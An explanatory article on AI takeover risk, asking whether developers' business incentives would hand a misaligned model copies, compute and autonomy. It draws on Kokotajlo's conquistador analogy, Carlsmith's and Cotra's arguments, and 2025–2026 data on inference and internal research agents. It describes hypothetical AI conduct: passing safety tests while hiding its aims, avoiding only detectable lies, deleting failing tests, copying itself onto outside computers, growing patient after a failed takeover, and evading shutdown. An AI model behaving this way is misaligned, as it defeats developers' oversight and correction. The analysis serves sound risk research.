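# Commercial incentives that push developers to give AI systems more compute, copies and autonomy

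## The argument that developers would supply a misaligned AI's forces

The companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have ordinary business reasons to run many copies of each model, buy more computing power for them and let them work with less supervision. People who write about AI takeover, a future in which AI systems take lasting control of society away from humans, worry that these incentives could help an AI whose aims differ from its developer's. Such an AI would need forces to take control, but it might not have to gather them, because the developer would already be paying for them. The opposing argument is that the developer also owns the machines, loses money when an AI misuses them and can switch them off.

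### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

The question grew out of a dispute about sixteenth-century history. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo described three small forces that overcame far larger opponents within a few years. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. Two years later he took Tenochtitlan, the capital of an Aztec empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, took the emperor hostage and governed through him, then through puppet rulers. By 1513, Afonso de Albuquerque had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with around a thousand Portuguese soldiers and sometimes from enemies with more cannons than he had.

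Kokotajlo argued against the belief that an AI would need overwhelming superiority to take over. On his reading, the conquerors had technology and cunning that were "better but not that much better" than their opponents', and an AI might succeed with a similar advantage. He warned that he was no historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI. When Matthew Barnett and other readers objected that disease accounted for much of the conquerors' success, he limited his claim to times of chaos, then withdrew the limit after reading three history books. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he also said that the reading had not changed his overall opinion.

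Another objection matters more here. The conquerors came from somewhere. Spain and Portugal built their ships, made their armour and could send more men, and an AI has no such country behind it. Kokotajlo had partly met this point in advance: he wrote that the conquests were "more or less completed without support from home", though he granted that both countries sent some reinforcements and that Afonso had more help than the other two. His own figures suggest that this understates the help. Cortés landed with about 500 Spaniards and lost many of them when he fled Tenochtitlan in 1520, yet he had about 1,000 Spanish troops for the final assault in May 1521. At least half of those men must have arrived after he did. (Native allies, 80,000 to 200,000 of them, outnumbered the Spaniards many times over, so Spain was never his main source of manpower.)

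The objection has some force, a point conceded in the reply to it. An AI would also have a sponsor, its developer, which would buy the chips, start the copies and grant the permissions for its own reasons. The developer would not need to sympathise with the AI's aims, or even know about them.

### The expedition of 1520

Many of the Spaniards Cortés later commanded came from a force that had orders to arrest him. Carlos Brokmann (2020) recounts in *La expedición de Pánfilo de Narváez y la Batalla de Cempoala* that Diego Velázquez, the governor of Cuba, had commissioned Cortés to explore the mainland and trade there. Once Cortés and his men saw how rich the country was, they set up a town council to escape the governor's authority, marched inland and collected treasure to win over the king. Velázquez then paid for a second, larger expedition under Pánfilo de Narváez to subdue Cortés.

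Narváez's expedition had 19 ships, 600 to 800 Spaniards, about 1,000 indigenous people, about 80 horses and 10 or 12 pieces of artillery, by Brokmann's count. Storms sank six of the ships and drowned 50 men. Narváez made his base in the town of Cempoala. Cortés marched on him with 266 Spanish soldiers and a few indigenous warriors, attacked in heavy rain on 27 May 1520 and quickly captured the guns and the cavalry. Narváez lost an eye and spent two years as a prisoner. Cortés offered the defeated soldiers a share in the wealth of Tenochtitlan, and according to Nancy Fitch's *The Narváez Expedition* (2004), most of them joined him.

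Accounts differ on how many men Narváez had. Fitch gives over a thousand soldiers, and an archived Wikipedia article, *Pánfilo de Narváez*, gives 1,400 men, which would put the odds against Cortés between a little over two to one and more than five to one. Even on the lowest count, if most of the survivors changed sides, they about doubled the Spanish force that Cortés had brought to Cempoala. Brokmann concludes that Cortés gained important reinforcements he would never otherwise have received.

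A sponsor can therefore reinforce someone it means to stop. But this is only one case, and it differs from the AI argument in ways that weaken the comparison. Velázquez lost an army to Cortés in 1520 rather than choosing to supply him. The soldiers had their own desires, which gold could satisfy, and Velázquez could not recall them from across the sea, whereas a developer keeps its chips in data centres, where it can cut the power. The original commission may be a closer parallel. Velázquez backed Cortés in the hope of gain, before he had reason to know that Cortés would disobey, and according to the argument, AI companies are in roughly the same position.

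### Basic terms

Several words in this debate have a narrower meaning than in everyday speech.

- A *misaligned AI* is an AI system that pursues aims its developer did not intend and would not approve. An example would be a coding model whose aim is to pass tests, and which deletes the tests that its program fails.
- A *copy*, or instance, is one running session of a trained model. If a thousand customers are each in conversation with the same model, a thousand copies are running.
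- An *agent* is a copy that has tools and a task and takes many steps by itself: it reads a bug report, finds the faulty code, writes a repair, runs it and tries again if the repair fails.
- *Compute* is the computing power that goes into training a model or running it. Engineers measure it in operations, chips or money, so a company that rents 10,000 more chips for a month has bought compute.
- *Inference* means running a trained model to get work out of it, as opposed to training it. Every answer from a chatbot uses some.
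- *Autonomy* is how much an agent may do, for how long and with which permissions, before a human must approve or review. An agent that has to ask before each command has little of it, and one that may change a live website overnight has a good deal.
- *Internal deployment* is a developer's use of its own models, often unreleased ones, for work inside the company. Engineers who have an unreleased model write the training code for its successor are deploying it internally.

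### The four premises

With those terms in hand, the reply to the home-society objection becomes an argument with four premises.

1. Developers have strong business reasons to supply a capable model with copies, compute and autonomy.
2. They would do this for a model that they have not shown to be aligned.
3. What they supply would serve the model's own aims, if those aims differ from the developer's.
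4. They would not restrain the model, or withdraw what they supplied, in time.

The conclusion is that a misaligned AI would have forces that its developer had paid for. The premises do not establish that any AI will be misaligned, and the conclusion follows only if all four are true. A company could give a lot of compute to a model it barely understands, as premises 1 and 2 describe, and still lose nothing if the compute is useless for anything but the assigned task, or if an engineer can take it back in a minute.

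Premise 2 requires only that a company hand a data centre to an AI system without good evidence about whether the system is hostile. Hardly anyone expects a company to do this with a system it knows to be hostile.

### Carlsmith on incentives

Much of the support for premise 1 comes from a longer argument by Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) sets out six premises leading to the permanent disempowerment of humanity by 2070. The second is that there will be strong incentives to build and deploy AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering or business strategy. They make plans and carry them out. They also have what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness, meaning they understand the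 world well enough to work out, about as well as a human could, what would follow if they had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning them off.

He gives three reasons to expect such systems and puts the most weight on their usefulness. Selling a product or running a series of experiments means choosing actions for their effects in circumstances that nobody has fully worked out in advance, so a system that cannot plan will be of limited help. Second, training one general planner and adapting it to many jobs may be the cheapest way to automate them. Third, planning might emerge in any sufficiently sophisticated system, even if its developers didn't try to produce it.

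Carlsmith uses the word "incentive" broadly. In his example, people will pay well for tables, and the cheapest way to make a table is out of flammable wood. This creates an incentive to make flammable tables, even though every customer would be just as happy with a fireproof one. The argument about AI developers uses the word in the same sense. A company can have an incentive to build an AI that could turn its resources against the company, even if no company wants such an AI, as long as the profitable product is also the risky one.

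His premise is narrower than premise 1, however. It concerns what kind of system companies will build, and leaves open how many copies they will run or how much compute each will get. He comes closer to premise 1 on autonomy. He thinks that as AI systems grow faster and more sophisticated, the humans in a process will increasingly slow it down, so efficiency will push towards complete automation. He also describes an alternative, in which a company could automate a chief executive's planning with several limited systems. One would propose plans, another would estimate their effect on earnings, and a third would predict whether a panel of judges would find them legal and ethical. People could do some of the steps themselves, as a check on the rest.

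In discussing premise 2, Carlsmith asks why anyone would deploy a system that will later seek power against its developer's wishes. He worries about systems that do well in every test, since he does not expect companies to deploy ones that misbehave openly and are therefore useless. He compares the worrying systems to a breed of chimpanzee, cleverer than humans, that scientists keep in a laboratory and reward with food for designing vaccines. The chimps don't particularly want to help, and would take power for themselves if that got them more food. If a pandemic broke out, he thinks, there would be great pressure to use their abilities in ways that gave them influence outside the laboratory, even if people suspected the danger.

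### Cotra's story of "Alex"

Ajeya Cotra, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, added copies and compute to the argument in her 2022 report *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*. It describes an imaginary company, Magma, that trains a single model, Alex, to do any research work a scientist could do at a computer. Alex first learns to predict text and video, then to imitate people at work, and then goes through reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a model's behaviour by scoring its attempts at tasks. Much of the scoring is based on human judgements, and the judges sometimes prefer a misleading answer to an honest one. Alex therefore learns to look safe and helpful whether or not it is, and it passes every safety test that Magma's researchers can devise.

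Magma then deploys hundreds of thousands or millions of copies on research that matters to its profits, such as better chips, robots and AI training software. From here the supply feeds itself, by three routes:

- Better chip designs let Magma run more copies on the same hardware budget.
- Anything the copies earn, from improved products to drug research or trading, can go into buying more hardware, which runs more copies.
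- Research on AI itself lets each unit of compute support more copies, and lets each copy do more.

Each step Magma takes is a sensible investment, and nobody there decides to give Alex the forces it would need to take control. Meanwhile the staff understand less and less of what happens in the data centre, until they can judge only crude results such as whether profits are rising. Cotra argues that at that stage taking control would best serve Alex's aims, whether its training had led it to maximise its scores or to pursue something else.

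The story shows how the four premises could all hold at once, but it is weaker evidence that they do, because Cotra assumes some of them. She assumes that Magma keeps working towards the most powerful model it can train, without pausing at a dangerous level, and that it takes only the most basic precautions against a takeover. Those two assumptions cover most of premise 2 and a good part of premise 4. She says she makes them to see what would happen without special efforts, not because she believes them. She also thinks a different scenario is most likely, with slower progress and more division of labour between models. But she doubts that everyone would stop in time, because she expects somebody, perhaps an authoritarian government, to race ahead and the rest to feel pressure to keep up.

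### Which premise each objection attacks

One way to resist premise 1 is to deny that profit requires this kind of AI. Carlsmith points out that translating languages or classifying proteins takes no strategic planning, and that specialised tools often beat general ones. He says he would be substantially comforted if planning systems turned out not to be especially useful. Developers might then still buy enormous amounts of compute, but they would use it to run software that has no goals. He also noted in 2021 that most AI systems at the time either did not plan or lacked strategic awareness, though the spread of agents since then has weakened that point. Cost is another reason for doubt, since a business has reason to run an extra copy only while the copy's work is worth more than its compute costs.

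One objection to premise 2 is that unsafe products are bad business. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner led to about $20 billion in direct costs and tens of billions more in cancelled orders, according to an estimate Carlsmith cites. An AI company that had a similar disaster could expect a similar response from customers and regulators. The objection is strong for faults that show up in use. Cotra answers that ordinary training would remove exactly those faults, such as prejudiced remarks or agents that delete a customer's code, because they hurt sales. The resulting product would seem safe and sell well, but the risk of takeover would be unchanged. The disagreement is over whether fixing the failures that cost a company money early on would also reduce the risk of takeover.

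Premise 3 faces the objection that a deployed copy adds to a misaligned model's forces only if it can act on the model's aims, either while it does its job or after it stops. A copy that answers billing questions all day might be unable to, since it has an assigned task, a limited set of tools, and a human or a program that checks its output. Copies might also fail to act together. Cotra's story mostly treats the copies of Alex as one party with one strategy. Their common training makes that plausible, since nobody would have to win them over with gold, as Cortés did with Narváez's men. But copies with different tasks and information could still end up pursuing different goals.

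The objection that the developer owns the machines bears mainly on premise 4. Carlsmith uses "correction" to mean that people notice an AI seeking power and stop it. Some correction is easy, as when a laboratory sees that a model has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. A model that had copied itself onto an unknown number of outside computers would be much harder to correct. He expects weaker systems to misbehave first, in places where people can catch them, and thinks these warnings should prompt more care, but he doubts they will be enough. A developer that penalises lying may teach a model to avoid only the lies that get caught, and more capable models will be better at predicting what their developer would detect. The same thing happens on a larger scale in Cotra's story, when Magma gives a low score to a failed attempt to seize control and this makes Alex more patient.

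Both of those examples concern retraining, which works only if it changes the model's aims. A developer can also take away permissions, stop copies or reduce their compute without knowing what the model's aims are. But it has to notice the problem while these controls still work, and accept losing any revenue the copies brought in.

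## Copies: why one trained model is run many times

A developer pays to train a model once. Training produces a large file of numbers, the model's parameters, and the developer can start a copy by loading that file onto any suitable set of chips. Each additional copy adds only the cost of inference, which means the chips it occupies and the electricity they use. Software companies also spend most of their money before the first sale, but each copy of a large AI model keeps costing a substantial amount for as long as it runs.

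Training a model earns nothing until customers use it. OpenAI and Anthropic get their revenue when customers use copies of a model, either by subscription or by paying per token (a fragment of text, about three-quarters of an English word). A developer gives up profit whenever it turns away a customer who would pay more than it costs to run the model. Customers can also save money, though only on jobs that the model can do. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, published by the research organisation Epoch AI, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 could do a debugging job for $1 to $10 that would take a software engineer an hour and cost $50 to $100.

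Developers commit to chips years before they know how many customers they will have, which adds to the pressure to run more copies. International Business Times' *When Is Anthropic's IPO?* describes an equipment lease in Anthropic's share filing that requires about $125.2 billion in rent over five years, or roughly $69 million a day, whether the chips are busy or idle. Once Anthropic has signed, running another copy at any price above the cost of electricity and upkeep is better than leaving chips idle. A developer can also use spare chips for its own research, so weak customer demand would not necessarily mean fewer copies.

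### How many copies a training budget buys

Two rules of thumb give a rough answer. To generate one token, a model uses each of its parameters in about one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations per token. Training takes more, because the computer has to process each token of the training text and then work out how to adjust every parameter, and the second step costs about twice as much as the first. This makes 6N operations per token, or 6ND for a training text of D tokens. If a developer spent the same budget again on inference, it could generate

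6ND ÷ 2N = 3D tokens,

or three times as many tokens as the model trained on. The size of the model drops out, since a model with twice the parameters costs twice as much per token both to train and to run.

Suppose a model was trained on 20 trillion tokens. The training budget would be enough to generate 60 trillion. A copy that writes 50 tokens a second without stopping produces about 1.6 billion in a year, so the same budget would run about 38,000 copies for a year.

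That calculation treats the training budget as something used only once. A developer that keeps its training chips can run more copies at a time. *Counting AGIs*, an essay on how many human-level AI systems a developer could run at first, takes 100 days as a typical length for a training run. The same chips could then generate another 60 trillion tokens every 100 days, enough to run about 139,000 copies at once for as long as the developer keeps the chips.

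The essay also cites Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, who estimated that the chips that trained GPT-4 could run about 300,000 copies of it at once. He assumed 115 days of training and copies that produce ten tokens a second. The 3D rule gives the same answer if GPT-4 trained on 10 trillion tokens, the figure his method implies. Davidson assumed that parameters and data would each grow tenfold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and tenfold again from GPT-5 to GPT-6. The extra parameters don't change the number of copies, but the extra data multiplies it by ten each time, so he predicted 3 million copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6.

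One method in *Counting AGIs* gives only 7,814 to 90,234 copies, even for an enormous future training run. It uses the ratio of training compute to inference compute from GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020. The compute used to train GPT-3 would have been enough to run it for only 900 billion tokens. By the 3D rule, this corresponds to 300 billion tokens of training text, about one sixty-seventh of the amount in the example above. *Counting AGIs* ranks this method as its least appealing, and there seems to be little reason to expect a much later model to have GPT-3's ratio.

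The 3D rule omits several factors, which do not all change its result in the same direction. Long contexts matter most for agents. An agent halfway through a long job may have hundreds of thousands of tokens of instructions, code and past results, which the chips have to hold in memory and read for each new token. Memory can then run out while there is still plenty of arithmetic capacity. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimated that the world's AI chips could serve 4.6 times as many agent requests in mid-2026 as a year earlier, although their raw computing power had grown only 2.6-fold, because newer chips handle this kind of work much better. According to a Russian news report on the finding, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the estimate assumes an agent with 262,000 tokens already in memory. In a check on a real model, Kimi K3, Nvidia's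 GB300 chip delivered only about half the predicted output.

Reinforcement learning, by contrast, raises the estimate, because the model attempts each task many times, and those attempts add to the cost of training without making the finished model more expensive to run. A developer that spends heavily on reinforcement learning could afford more than 3D tokens of inference for what it spent on training. The calculation also ignores the chips that developers continue to buy after training ends.

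### Karnofsky's several hundred million

In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, made a far higher estimate. Assuming human-level AI arrived around 2036, he estimated that its developer could use the computing power used to build it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each, equivalent to 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. He argued that this many AI systems could defeat humanity if they acted together against it, even if they were no cleverer than people.

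His footnotes give the two numbers behind the estimate. Training would take 10³⁰ operations, and running one copy would take 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. He adapted both numbers from an earlier report by Cotra, who estimated how much computing such a system would need partly from the computing power of the human brain. His figure for running a copy is a tenth of her central estimate, which by itself makes the number of copies ten times larger. But he noted that her central estimates for training and running, taken together, would give even more copies than his.

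Several hundred million copies is about 8,000 times the 38,000 in the earlier example, and nearly all of the gap comes from Karnofsky's larger training budget. A model that uses 10¹⁴ operations a second to produce 50 tokens a second needs 2 trillion operations per token, which by the 2N rule means it has a trillion parameters. Training that model on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, and Karnofsky's budget is about 8,000 times as large.

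It is unclear how a developer would spend 10³⁰ operations on a model of that size. Ordinary training would need about 170 quadrillion tokens of text to use that much compute, so most of the budget would probably have to go to something else, such as reinforcement learning. If the developer enlarged the model along with the data, at Davidson's ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter, the same 10³⁰ operations would run about 3.5 million copies for a year. The budget itself is more plausible for the date he chose. *Counting AGIs* extends an Epoch AI projection in which the largest feasible training run passes 10³⁰ operations in 2034.

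Readers also asked Karnofsky what would happen if a company spent nearly all its money on training and could not afford to run the model afterwards. He replied that investors who had paid for a speculative project would probably pay at least as much again once it had worked. This seems right, and a company that owned its training chips could also use them to run the model.

In a more serious reply, one critic accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but argues that the number of copies matters less than Karnofsky thought. The critic asks what a manager would do with a million new staff. A thousand robots in a mine might be easy to direct, but a thousand office workers need job descriptions, a hierarchy and a way to stay out of each other's way. New medicines and machines need physical trials, regulatory approval and buyers, which all take time, and the first developer might have only six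 months to two years before its rivals caught up. The critic concedes that research may be easier to divide up and that AI supervisors could manage AI workers, but expects rivalry between governments to shape the outcome more than the size of the workforce does.

This reply affects both the argument about the developer's incentives and the argument about takeover. If it were hard to find work for so many copies, premise 1 would be weaker. But if far fewer would be enough for a takeover, as the critic believes, the argument about supplied forces does not need hundreds of millions of copies.

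### What OpenAI could run in 2025

A large developer has far more compute for inference than one would expect from a single training budget. Denain and colleagues estimated from press reports about OpenAI's chips that in 2025 the company had the equivalent of about 480,000 Nvidia H100s for running models, or 44% of its total. They combined this with a separate estimate based on the number of ChatGPT messages and arrived at about 19 trillion tokens a day. At that rate, OpenAI would need just over three days to generate the 60 trillion tokens in the earlier example.

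The number of workers this equals depends on how many tokens match a day of human work. People think at about 380 words a minute, or around 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. If a token from GPT-5 were worth as much as a token of human thought, OpenAI's output would equal the work of 80 million people. But in tests by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to a million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, OpenAI's output would equal the work of 2.4 to 24 million people.

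Denain and colleagues combined the two methods to get a median estimate of 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. They call the calculation speculative and stress that OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million employees, because the AI of 2025 could do only some of an employee's tasks. Even the bottom of the range is about 40 times the combined staff of the leading AI companies, which Epoch AI estimates at roughly 10,000.

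### Revenue and the commitments behind it

Anthropic's finances are better documented than OpenAI's because it had to publish a prospectus before listing its shares. International Business Times reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from about $1.2 billion a year earlier, and that computing and infrastructure cost it $8.95 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026) gives revenue of $33.2 billion over nine months, so the third quarter alone must have brought in about $16.9 billion, more than the previous two quarters combined. The prospectus also shows $900.9 billion in committed infrastructure spending. That is more than 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, so Anthropic's plans depend on selling far more inference than it does now.

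All of these figures come from the company. International Business Times calls the finances in the filing audited, but American rules let a company include part-year figures that no auditor has checked, so the half-year and nine-month numbers may be unaudited. Whether Anthropic makes money depends on the measure. It reported an operating loss of $693 million for the half-year, while WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) gives an "adjusted" operating income of $1.6 billion, also from the prospectus.

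The shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the offering raised $81.3 billion, a record for a stock-market debut. WGCU gives a total of more than $107 billion because it adds the shares that Anthropic planned to sell privately to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. At the end of the first day, Anthropic's market value was about $1.3 trillion, or $1.8 trillion including shares the company may still have to issue, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Even the lower value is about 19 times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. Anthropic's managers now answer to investors who are counting on a lot of growth to justify that price.

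OpenAI is not publicly traded, and its latest revenue figures come from unnamed sources. The Paypers cites a source who told Reuters in October 2026 that OpenAI had given investors an annualised revenue figure of $50 billion and a projection of $70 billion for the end of the year. Annualised revenue is revenue from a recent short period scaled up to a full year. OpenAI declined to comment. In September, Axios had reported, also from unnamed sources, that annualised revenue was already close to $70 billion. Unless the two figures measure different things, one of them is wrong. The Reuters source also said that OpenAI had cut the prices of its cheaper models and had reported that usage rose as a result.

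Much of the money for chips comes from the large technology companies that build data centres and rent them out. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking amounted to 1.4% of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7% before the boom. Only some of this spending goes towards copies of the most capable models. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. Epoch AI suggests that much of the rest went to smaller developers, models that anyone can download and software such as recommendation systems. It thinks OpenAI and Anthropic could take a much larger share within a few years.

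### Whether customers want that many copies

The supply of chips may grow faster than the demand for agents. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) calculated how many agents could run on the chips made from 2025 to 2027. Epoch AI's full report puts the number at 33 to 171 million at once for the most capable models. Since agents work nights and weekends, they would supply as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents with a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro.

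If the leading developers keep growing fivefold a year, their combined revenue will reach an annual rate of roughly $1 trillion by the end of 2027. But Li and Bye estimate that if just a fifth of the new compute served paying customers at current prices, those customers would have to spend $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. They leave open whether demand will catch up or there will be a glut of agents.

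Prices are unlikely to stay where they are. Epoch AI finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. Cheaper agents should attract more customers, as OpenAI's price cuts apparently did. But a developer whose prices fell that fast would have to sell thirteen times as much of the same work a year later to earn the same revenue, or offer something better. This matters for the takeover argument because a price war could lead developers to run more copies, at least until investors stopped funding it.

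The evidence on demand is mixed. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, agents overtook human users in February 2026. By August they accounted for 7.3 trillion tokens against 1.4 trillion for humans, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. But more than 85% of the agents' tokens came from text the system had already processed and stored, which costs customers much less than new text. The figures also cover only one platform and measure tokens rather than spending.

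Surveys suggest that companies are using more agents but have seen little profit from them so far. Tom's Hardware reports that in the consulting firm McKinsey's 2026 survey, 40% of respondents from large organisations said they were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share of companies reporting any effect on their profits stayed flat. Companies may still be learning how to use agents, and a company whose staff approve every action will not get much out of running many of them. But few companies will keep adding agents for years if their profits do not improve.

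Chip shortages cap the number of copies without weakening the developer's reasons to run them. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds them data quickly, and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor. Epoch AI estimates that four chip designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, took over 90% of the world's supply of both in 2025. The memory maker Micron expects shortages of memory and storage to get worse in 2027 and 2028. Electricity may later become the tighter limit. *Counting AGIs* uses a projection in which power is the constraint on the largest training runs from 2030.

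When compute is scarce, developers can charge more for their best models. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that everyday users would then move to smaller, cheaper models, while customers willing to pay would keep access to the most capable ones. Developers would run fewer copies of the strongest model than demand alone would support, and those copies would go to the work that customers valued most.

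## Compute: the drive to automate AI research

Some of a model's heaviest users work for the company that trained it. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic use agents to write code and run experiments for the next model, on chips that could otherwise serve paying customers. Judging by Denain and colleagues' estimate, OpenAI probably kept about half its chips for training and experiments in 2025, before its researchers made much use of agents.

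### Why keep compute that customers would pay for

A developer can sell an hour of inference only once, but an improvement to the model benefits every copy it runs afterwards. Suppose a developer could sell $50 billion of inference a year but reserves 5% of it for research agents, giving up $2.5 billion in sales. If the agents' work lets it charge 5.3% more for the other 95%, it recovers those lost sales within a year. A developer with twice the sales could run the same agents and break even with a price increase of about 2.6%, so the case for spending on research gets stronger as the business grows.

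Research can also make a model cheaper to run, and because prices are dropping so fast, a developer that neglects this research soon falls behind.

The developer can also use a new model for its own research before outside researchers have access to it, as the newsletter The Rundown AI points out. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's recent gains came from unreleased models, three of which had finished training between July and October 2026. This early access also matters for the takeover argument, because the newest model starts receiving compute and research work when the developer has had the least time to test it.

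### How the loop works

A model that helps to build a better model creates a feedback loop. Researchers often call the extreme form *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI system designs and trains its successor without human help, though OpenAI uses the phrase for any process in which AI speeds up the development of later AI. The version that companies are running today has people at every stage:

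1. The developer trains a model and gives it to its own staff.
2. Agents running on the model write code, start experiments, watch them and analyse the results, so that researchers can test more ideas.
3. Researchers put the ideas that work into the next training run, which produces a better model than the same compute would otherwise have bought.
4. The new model takes over from the old one as research assistant, and the developer spends part of what it earns on more chips.

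The second step can run short of compute. A researcher with an idea for a better training method usually tries it on small models and then on larger ones, and every trial needs chips. If the chips are already busy, agents that suggest ten times as many ideas will mostly lengthen the queue. Agents need chips too, so a company that keeps adding agents eventually has too few chips left to test their ideas. Improvements that work separately also don't always work together in one large training run.

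People also slow the loop down. They have to decide which ideas deserve an expensive experiment and check the agents' work, since code that looks finished may contain a mistake that ruins a training run. In its report *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), OpenAI warns that a failure at any one step can hold up the whole process. It expects researchers to spend a growing share of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate.

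Suppose a project takes ten weeks. Agents can do five weeks' worth of the work, and people spend the other five waiting for experiments, choosing between ideas and checking results. If the agents do their half twelve times as fast, the project takes 5.4 weeks, which makes the company about 1.8 times as fast. Even agents that worked instantly would only double its speed. Human judgement, review and waiting would then take up almost all the remaining time, which gives the company a reason to automate judgement and review as well.

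### What OpenAI reported in September and November

The September report valued agents' work at API prices, the rates outside customers pay to use a model through their own software. By mid-August 2026, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation was using more than $600 of inference a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. Usage had been close to zero in February. Willison (2026) noted on his blog that the steepest part of the rise began in late July.

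The report also found that agents ran for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. Until June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'.

The 3.1 figure measures how long agents run, not how much they accomplish. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts it to 24.8 hours of running time, added up across agents that work at the same time, including subagents that other agents start. An agent that spends the night on a hopeless approach adds as many hours as one that finds a real improvement. Fortune (2026) nonetheless described the figure as more than three days of "research output" for every day that human researchers work. OpenAI later quoted the figure in an essay about how more capable models lead customers to spend more, so the company has a commercial interest in how people read it.

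OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (18 November 2026) shows much higher use. The September values in the table come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

| Inference per researcher per day, at API prices | Mid-August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | over $600 | $1,500 | $2,400 |
| 90th percentile | over $7,000 | $11,000 | $23,000 |

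By October, each researcher was running 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day, 11 times as many as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). That is nearly 46 hours of running time, or about two agents working around the clock. The figure is not directly comparable with September's 3.1, which was per day of human labour. If researchers work five days a week, the October figure comes to about 8 per working day.

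Use varies widely over the day and between people. A Russian news report on the November findings, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), says that by mid-October more than two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over 10% were running at least 16. Infobae specifies that the four-agent figure refers to peak use.

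OpenAI does not pay its own list prices, so these sums overstate what it spends to run the agents. They are a better guide to the sales it gives up, if customers would have bought the capacity. Those lost sales are probably small relative to its revenue. If half of researchers use at least $2,400 a day and a tenth use at least $23,000, the average must be at least $3,260 a day. For an illustrative research staff of 1,000, that would be about $1.2 billion a year, or 2.4% of the $50 billion annualised revenue figure that OpenAI reportedly gave investors.

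The share could grow quickly. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimates that rate by fitting a trend to the spending. Within six months at that rate, research agents in the example above would be using as much inference as OpenAI now sells. Growth will therefore have to slow unless OpenAI gets many more chips or takes them from customers and experiments. At the median, growth may already be slowing, since the increase from September to October was 62%.

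### How often the agents succeed

OpenAI used another AI system to read the records of agents' sessions and judge whether each task had succeeded. For the September report, OpenAI grouped tasks by how long they would take a person and left out those with an uncertain outcome. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. In the November report, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%.

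Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% of the time at launching them and 25% at writing the software that runs finished models. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents. The figures overstate the models' progress if researchers learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly, and understate it if researchers became more ambitious.

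Researchers still credited people with most of the important ideas. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and staff who worked on its pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, attributed every central idea to a person, Infobae reports. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the day of the November report, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Staff in post-training and safety monitoring said people had come up with all the ideas they named for both models.

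The September report has similar findings. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of research work and found that high-level planning made up only a tiny part of it. Technical help and monitoring were among the fastest-growing types. OpenAI's research infrastructure teams held office hours to help researchers with their experiments, but attendance fell so far that one team stopped holding them. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company also had much more compute than a year earlier, so the agents do not explain the whole increase.

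### What researchers would give up to keep their agents

According to the November report, OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would trade to keep advanced coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* gives the sample as 101 members of the research division.

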